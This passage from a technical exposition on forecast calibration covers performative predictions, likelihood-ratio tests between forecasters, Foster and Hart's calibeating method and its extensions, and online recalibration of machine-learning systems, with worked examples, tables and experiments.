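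Calibration does no better in this example. Runs occur on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast and on 2% of the days with a 2% forecast, so both agencies are perfectly calibrated. The agency that causes 900 runs would have no reason to change its forecasts if it were judged by calibration alone.

Calibration can help when only one forecast is consistent with its own effects, as in the earlier example of the navigation service. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a gradual response, in which the actual probability is a weighted average of the forecast and the probability the event would otherwise have had. If the forecast has a weight of 0.9 and the underlying risk of a run is 2%, forecasting 50% every day leads to runs on 45.2% of days. Over 1,000 days, the calibration error is about 48, while the regret against the best constant forecast is only 2.3. Forecasting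 2% every day, the only calibrated constant forecast, would have reduced the total squared loss from 250 to 19.6.

Calibrated forecasts may still be the worst available. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that predictions can influence events and still be calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find such predictions efficiently when people's response to a forecast doesn't change over time. But in one of his examples, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when that is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a value just above it is smoothly calibrated but has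 a squared loss of about 0.25 per round, nearly the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the event's probability 1% and the loss only 0.01.

Policy regret would favour the forecast of 0%, because it takes the effects of a forecast into account, but it could also reward a harmful forecast. If panic made a run certain, an agency that forecast 100% every day would cause a run every day and have a perfect score. Regret can avoid this if the loss includes the damage that runs cause, but calibration can't, because it depends only on whether forecasts match outcomes.

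*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example of an epidemic in which no single forecast can be right. Suppose many infections will occur unless policymakers impose social distancing, which they do whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%. The outcome then contradicts every forecast, as it does with Dawid's adversary. The forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting infections both with and without distancing. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing.

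Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can reward dishonesty when forecasts affect decisions. For example, suppose a central bank guarantees deposits if the forecast chance of a run without a guarantee is at least 50%. The true chance of a run is 20% without a guarantee and 1% with one. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the bank offers no guarantee and the expected squared loss is 0.16. If the forecaster exaggerates the 20% to 60%, the bank guarantees deposits, only the 1% forecast is scored, and the expected loss falls to about 0.01.

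### Tests that compare forecasters

When the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, comparing forecasters can identify an expert, which testing one forecaster alone can't do. Foster and Vohra explain that the comparison requires some secrecy. If an ignorant forecaster knows both the rival's method and the rule for choosing a winner, the two together amount to an ordinary test, and by Sandroni's theorem the ignorant forecaster can pass it.

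Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's test is a kind of likelihood ratio test. The ratio starts at 1, and each day the tester multiplies it by the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose an expert knows that the weather stays the same with probability 80% and says so, while the other forecaster always says 50%. The ratio is multiplied by 1.6 when the weather stays the same and by 0.4 when it changes, so it typically reaches 100 to 1 in the expert's favour after about 25 days. If one forecaster states the true probabilities, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 to 1 in the other's favour is at most 1%.

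The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic losses, so the test compares their regrets. Foster and Vohra report that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version can reach any desired precision within a fixed time and requires no knowledge of nature, but it assumes that one of the two forecasters is informed.

For the test to work, the ignorant forecaster also must not see the expert's forecast first. Someone who sees ten forecasts each morning and averages them using exponential weights has a total logarithmic loss at most ln 10 higher than the best forecaster's. The likelihood ratio in the best forecaster's favour therefore never exceeds 10 to 1, however long the test runs.

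The cross-calibration test of Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart checks whether each forecaster is calibrated conditional on what the others said. In the same weather, the forecaster who always says 50% fails, because it rains on 80% of the days when the expert says 80%. An ignorant forecaster can hedge by balancing past errors for each of its own forecast values, but to balance them separately for each of the expert's values as well, it would need to know what the expert will say that day.

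Foster and Vohra cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni about tests that compare forecasters to select one who knows the true probabilities. If none of them does, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass the test, whatever the outcomes.

A likelihood ratio can overwhelmingly favour one ignorant forecaster over another, because it only compares their accuracy. Suppose it rains on half of 1,000 days and the weather again tends to persist. If one forecaster always says 50% and the other always says 60%, the ratio ends at about 700 million to 1 in favour of the first, although neither has noticed that rain tends to follow rain.

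### What an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee

An ignorant forecaster can guarantee a good result under either benchmark, by hedging to keep calibration error low or by following others to keep regret low. A good result under either one therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is knowledgeable.

The objection is more damaging to calibration than to regret, because calibration error can't fall below zero. An expert and an ignorant forecaster can both come close to zero, which leaves the expert no room to score much better. Regret can be far below zero. In the example of weather that persists with probability 80%, the expert's expected squared loss over 1,000 days is 90 lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%.

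No method can guarantee a large lead over a forecaster who always says 50%, since the outcomes might be fair coin tosses. In that case 50% would be the true probability each time, and the chance of ever leading that forecaster by 100 to 1 in likelihood would be at most 1%. A large lead is therefore evidence that the events follow some pattern and that the leader's forecasts reflect it. The leader may have known the pattern beforehand, learned it from the record or copied it from someone else.

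## Gaining calibration without losing accuracy

A forecaster can be more accurate than its rivals and still be badly calibrated, like the one that says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. The hedging procedure would fix its calibration, but the procedure uses only its own past errors, so the forecaster would have to ignore everything it knows about the weather. In the paper that introduced calibeating, Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing its ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

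In hindsight, it is easy to gain calibration without losing accuracy. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event over the rounds where that forecast was made removes the calibration score K from the Brier score and leaves only the refinement score R. But nobody knows these final frequencies during the game. Calibeating, a blend of "calibration" and "beating", means bringing the Brier score down to R while forecasting one round at a time, up to an error that vanishes as the rounds accumulate.

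### Replacing each forecast with a past frequency

In each round of Foster and Hart's method, a reference forecaster announces a forecast first. The method then finds the earlier rounds with the same reference forecast and forecasts the frequency of 1s in those rounds. If there are none, it can forecast anything, such as the reference forecast itself.

When the event occurs every other day and the reference forecaster gives it 75% on the days it occurs and 25% on the days it doesn't, the method copies the reference's forecasts for the first two days, then forecasts 100% or 0%, always correctly. Its total squared loss over 1,000 days is 0.125, compared with 62.5 for the reference forecaster.

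The ten-round record used earlier has less tidy outcomes:

| Round | Reference forecast | Earlier outcomes with that forecast | New forecast | Outcome | Loss of reference | Loss of new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | none | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
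| 6 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | | | 2.57 | 3.79 |

The new forecasts do worse here, because one or two past outcomes are a poor guide to a frequency. But if the same ten rounds repeat 100 times, the reference forecaster loses 257 in total and the new forecasts lose about 205. The best relabelling in hindsight would have lost 200.

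### Why the error stays small

The proof compares variance measured after the fact with variance measured round by round. Among the rounds that share a reference forecast, suppose the nth outcome differs from the average of the earlier ones by e. The new forecast is that earlier average, so its loss is e². Including the nth outcome moves the average by e/n and increases the sum of squared distances from the average by e²(1 − 1/n). That sum is the loss of the best relabelling in hindsight, so in this round the method's loss grows by e²/n more than the best relabelling's.

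Since e is at most 1, the shortfall after n rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is at most 1 + ln n. If the reference forecaster uses m different values over T rounds, the method's Brier score therefore exceeds R by at most

m(1 + ln T)/T.

With 11 values and a million rounds, this is about 0.00016. The bound holds on every sequence, even if an adversary controls both the outcomes and the reference forecasts. The reference forecasts can also be labels such as "a nice day" instead of numbers, because the method uses only the groups they create.

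Foster and Hart also prove that no method can make the error shrink faster than (ln T)/T. Their adversary picks a coin's bias at random and then tosses that coin every round, so the forecaster has to learn the bias from the outcomes. The forecaster can make the constant in front of (ln T)/T four times smaller by moving its early forecasts towards one half. On the nth use of a reference value, it gives a weight of 1 − 1/n to the past frequency and 1/n to the value one half. For large T, this matches the best constant possible when the reference forecaster always gives the same forecast.

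### Why the new forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated

If the reference forecaster always says 50%, all the rounds fall into one group and the method forecasts the running average. On a sequence of 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, forecasting the running average gives a calibration error of 347, as an earlier section showed. The method matches its benchmark, but its own forecasts are badly calibrated.

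One could calibeat the new forecasts, then calibeat the result, and so on, but the errors from each layer would add up. Foster and Hart avoid this by running a separate hedging procedure for each reference value. For example, one procedure runs only in rounds when the reference forecaster says 75%, and it balances its own past errors from those rounds. This groups the rounds by both the reference forecast and the new forecast.

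Splitting a group can only lower the variance within it, so a forecaster that matches the refinement score of these smaller groups at least matches the reference forecaster's, and is also calibrated. If both forecasters use the values 0, 0.1, …, 1, there are 121 possible groups. Over a million rounds, the expected calibration score is at most about 0.0043, and the Brier score exceeds the reference forecaster's refinement score by at most the same amount in expectation. More than half of that bound comes from the coarse grid.

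This version must randomise, like every method that guarantees ordinary calibration. Foster and Hart also give a deterministic version that calibeats the reference forecaster and is continuously calibrated.

### Several reference forecasters

The past-frequency method extends to several reference forecasters by grouping rounds by the combination of their forecasts. The combination may contain information that no single forecaster has. Suppose two forecasters each say 40% or 60%, the four combinations are equally common, and it rains exactly when the two agree. Whether either forecaster says 40% or 60%, it rains on half of those days, so relabelling one forecaster's forecasts can do no better than forecasting 50% every day. Grouping by both forecasts predicts every day correctly once each combination has come up.

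The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Five forecasters with 11 values each have 161,051 combinations, so a million rounds provide an average of only about six rounds for each.

In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calibeating each forecaster separately and then treating the corrected forecasters as experts. Combining five experts with Vovk's aggregating algorithm adds at most ½ ln 5, or about 0.8, to the best expert's total squared loss. Over a million rounds, the combined forecaster's loss exceeds the best refinement total among the five by at most about 42. However, this approach matches only the best single forecaster after relabelling, so it would miss the pattern in the example with two forecasters.

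### Calibeating as regret minimisation

The refinement score is the loss of the best constant forecast in each group, so calibeating is the same as having low regret against constants separately in each group. Chen and colleagues use this to turn any low-regret method into a calibeating method by running one copy for each reference value. Conversely, they prove that a lower bound on regret implies a lower bound on the calibeating error.

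The table gives their optimal rates for yes-or-no events, ignoring constants. The numbers assume a million rounds, 11 reference values per forecaster, and ten forecasters in the settings with more than one.

| Reference forecasters | Loss | Total error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | squared or logarithmic | m ln T | 152 |
| One | any bounded proper rule | √(mT) | 3,300 |
| N | squared or logarithmic | ln N + m ln T | 154 |
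| N | any bounded proper rule | √(T ln N) + √(mT) | 4,800 |

Chen and colleagues also improve the guarantee for a forecaster who must calibeat and be calibrated at once under squared loss. They combine a calibeating forecast with a low-swap-regret procedure, using a two-expert algorithm that favours the calibeating forecast. Apart from the effect of rounding to a grid, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the calibeating forecast by at most a constant, but it may exceed that of the swap-regret procedure by about √T.

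Chen and colleagues' method has a calibeating error of order m ln T and a total calibration score (T × K) of order √T, ignoring logarithms. Foster and Hart's randomised method has a rate of m^(2/3)T^(1/3) for both. In the example with 11 values and a million rounds, Chen and colleagues' rates give 152 for the calibeating error and 1,000 for the calibration score, while Foster and Hart's rate gives about 500 for both. Nobody knows whether a forecaster can have a calibeating error of order m ln T and a calibration score of order T^(1/3) at the same time.

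### When the scoring rule changes

Calibration under squared loss carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, by the argument given earlier for decision makers. One might expect calibeating to carry over too. Foster and Hart showed in 2026 that it doesn't, with these ten rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
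| Reference forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New forecast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so each one's average penalty equals its refinement score. The reference forecaster knows something about every round, while the new one is certain about four rounds and ignorant about the other six. Which of them is better depends on the penalty:

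| Penalty | Reference | New |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Spherical rule | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |
| Wrong guesses, when guessing the likelier outcome | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The spherical rule is a proper scoring rule with penalty 1 − q/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where q is the probability the forecast p gave to the actual outcome. The new forecaster calibeats the reference forecaster under squared loss but not under the other two penalties. All these differences persist if the ten rounds repeat forever.

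Grouping the rounds by both forecasts shows the weakness. In rounds 3 to 5, the reference forecast was 0.2, the new forecast was 0.5, and the event never happened. In rounds 6 to 8, the forecasts were 0.8 and 0.5, and the event always happened. The new forecaster could have avoided all its errors by using the reference forecasts, which it had already seen, to tell these two groups apart.

Foster and Hart therefore require the new forecaster to be calibrated within every such joint group, which they call complete calibeating. A forecaster who achieves it calibeats the reference forecaster under every bounded proper scoring rule. Anyone who acts on the new forecasts then has no regret and loses nothing by ignoring the reference forecaster. The randomised method with one hedging procedure per reference value already achieves complete calibeating.

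The simpler past-frequency method calibeats under every Lipschitz rule, meaning a proper rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but it can fail when the penalty changes abruptly. If the reference forecast is constant, the method forecasts the running average of past outcomes. The umbrella owner with a 50% threshold who followed that forecast against Dawid's adversary did worse than with either fixed action.

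The logarithmic loss causes a different problem because it has no upper limit. If the first few days with a given reference forecast are dry, the past frequency of rain is 0, and forecasting 0 incurs an infinite loss if it rains on the next such day. Fichtl and colleagues solve this by adding one imaginary round with each outcome, so that r events in n rounds give a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2). This one formula keeps the error logarithmic in T for squared loss, logarithmic loss, a family of losses between them and every Lipschitz rule. Users with different losses can therefore use the same corrected forecasts.

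### Recalibrating a machine-learning system online

Engineers correct the probabilities of machine-learning systems, usually by fitting a curve that maps past scores to observed frequencies. These corrections work if future cases resemble past ones. Kuleshov and Ermon's *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2017), which appeared five years before Foster and Hart's paper on calibeating, studies online recalibration, a correction meant to work on any sequence. The corrected forecasts must be calibrated up to a tolerance ε, and their average loss may exceed that of the original system, the baseline, by at most ε.

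This is a weaker target than calibeating, because the corrected forecasts only have to match the baseline's actual loss, including any loss from miscalibration. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal buckets and runs a separate calibrated forecaster in each. When the baseline forecasts 0.73, for example, the forecaster for the bucket from 0.7 to 0.8 makes the corrected forecast. A calibrated forecaster does about as well as any constant forecast, including 0.7, which is close to every baseline forecast in that bucket. The combined forecasts are therefore about as accurate as the baseline's, and they are also calibrated.

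Kuleshov and Ermon prove that gaining calibration without losing accuracy is impossible in general under a loss that isn't proper. Suppose the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1. A calibrated forecaster who sees no pattern predicts 1/3 every time and has an average absolute loss of 4/9, while a baseline that always predicts 0 averages only 1/3.

The buckets also slow down learning. A tolerance of 0.01 requires at least 100 buckets, and each may be used in only one round in 100, so the method needs about 100 times as many rounds as a single calibrated forecaster to reach the same error.

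*Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) extends the method to numerical outcomes such as electricity demand. The baseline forecast is a full probability distribution, and the method corrects the probability that the outcome falls below each level. Calibration here means that the outcome falls below the forecast's 90% level on 90% of rounds. A temperature forecaster could meet that requirement by setting the 90% level at 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten, but would fail the requirement to predict nearly as well as the baseline.

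Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, use Blackwell's theorem to cover many kinds of calibration at once. Their forecaster can drive its regret against several expert forecasters to zero along with its calibration errors, so in the long run it is calibrated and matches the best expert's score. The error falls in proportion to 1/√T, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. This works because their measure of calibration, like smooth calibration error, changes continuously with the forecast. In some versions, finding the required forecast is computationally hard, so they also offer faster approximate algorithms with weaker guarantees.

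### Experiments

Kuleshov and Ermon first tested their method on fair coin tosses, with a baseline that predicted 0.3 before every 0 and 0.7 before every 1. The recalibrated forecasts and those of an ordinary calibrated forecaster both had low calibration error after about 300 rounds. The ordinary forecaster always predicted 0.5, but the recalibrated forecasts became perfect. When an adversary chose the outcomes and the baseline was pure noise, the method learned to ignore the baseline, and its forecasts became calibrated but not very accurate.

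They then predicted type 1 diabetes from the genetic data of 3,443 people, 1,963 of whom had the disease. The baseline was a linear classifier that learned from one person at a time, and its raw scores were poorly calibrated outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Recalibration made the scores almost perfectly calibrated but did not improve accuracy, with a squared loss within 0.01 of the baseline's.

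Deshpande and colleagues corrected a Bayesian regression model on four public data sets. They compared their randomised method with a version that outputs the lottery's average and with a standard recalibration method for stable data. The table gives calibration scores at the end of each run. Each score is the sum of squared gaps between the expected and actual shares of outcomes in different parts of the forecast distribution, so lower is better.

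| Data set | No correction | Standard recalibration | Not randomised | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to water fleas | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| Toxicity to minnows | 0.0111 | 0.0097 | 0.0084 | 0.0031 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.3322 | 0.2857 | 0.1702 | 0.1156 |
| Comments on Facebook posts | 0.2510 | 0.0589 | 0.0623 | 0.0518 |

The randomised method had the lowest score every time, but its advantage varied. On the Facebook data, standard recalibration had already removed most of the error. The scores measure only calibration, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

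A second experiment tested whether better probabilities lead to better decisions. The task was to find the lowest point of an unknown function by trying one point at a time, using a model's uncertainty to choose each one. On one standard test function, the average result over five runs improved from −0.378 to −1.029, with standard errors of 0.146 and 0.002. On another it improved from 9.9 to 8.3, but the standard errors were about 3.5, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

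### Where relabelling stops helping

All these methods learn from rounds with the same or similar reference forecasts, so they need forecast values to recur. Foster and Hart give an example in which the reference forecaster uses each value exactly twice, and the event happens only on the second use. The refinement score is 0.25, but the past-frequency method forecasts 0 every time the event happens and has a Brier score of at least 0.5, however long the game lasts.

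Grouping similar values into buckets helps, but the number of buckets matters. In 1,000 rounds with 100 equally common buckets, each bucket has only ten rounds. Even with the improved version that pulls early forecasts towards one half, the bound on the loss added by learning is about 0.08 per round. With ten buckets it falls to 0.014, but the method then treats 0.71 and 0.79 as the same forecast.

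Rare forecasts remain a problem in either case. The method treats the reference forecast only as a label, so if the forecaster says 90% for the second time and it was dry after the first, the past frequency of rain for that label is 0%. A forecaster who is already well calibrated gains nothing from the correction but still loses accuracy while the method learns. The benchmark also allows only one replacement for each forecast value over the whole game. If it rains on 50% of the days with a 70% forecast in one decade and on 90% of them in the next, the best single replacement is still about 70%.

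Relabelling also can't separate days that the reference forecaster gave the same forecast, as when a forecaster says 50% every day while rainy and dry days alternate. Doing better requires more information, which can be as simple as whether it rained the day before. If the forecaster also groups days this way, the past-frequency method forecasts 50% on each of the first three days, losing 0.25 each time, and loses nothing after that.
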